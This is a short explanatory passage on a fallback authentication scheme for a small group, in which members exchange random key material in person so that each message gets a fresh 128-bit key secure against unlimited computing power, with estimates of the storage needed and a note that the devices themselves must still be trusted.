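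A group this small also has a fallback that does not rely on the unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. When two members meet, their devices can exchange 10 megabytes of random data, enough for 625,000 short messages with a fresh 128-bit key for each. With a suitable authentication scheme, these keys protect the messages even against a forger with unlimited computing power. Storing data for all 199 other members takes about 2 gigabytes. Members would still have to trust their phones, because an intruder on either device could read the stored keys.
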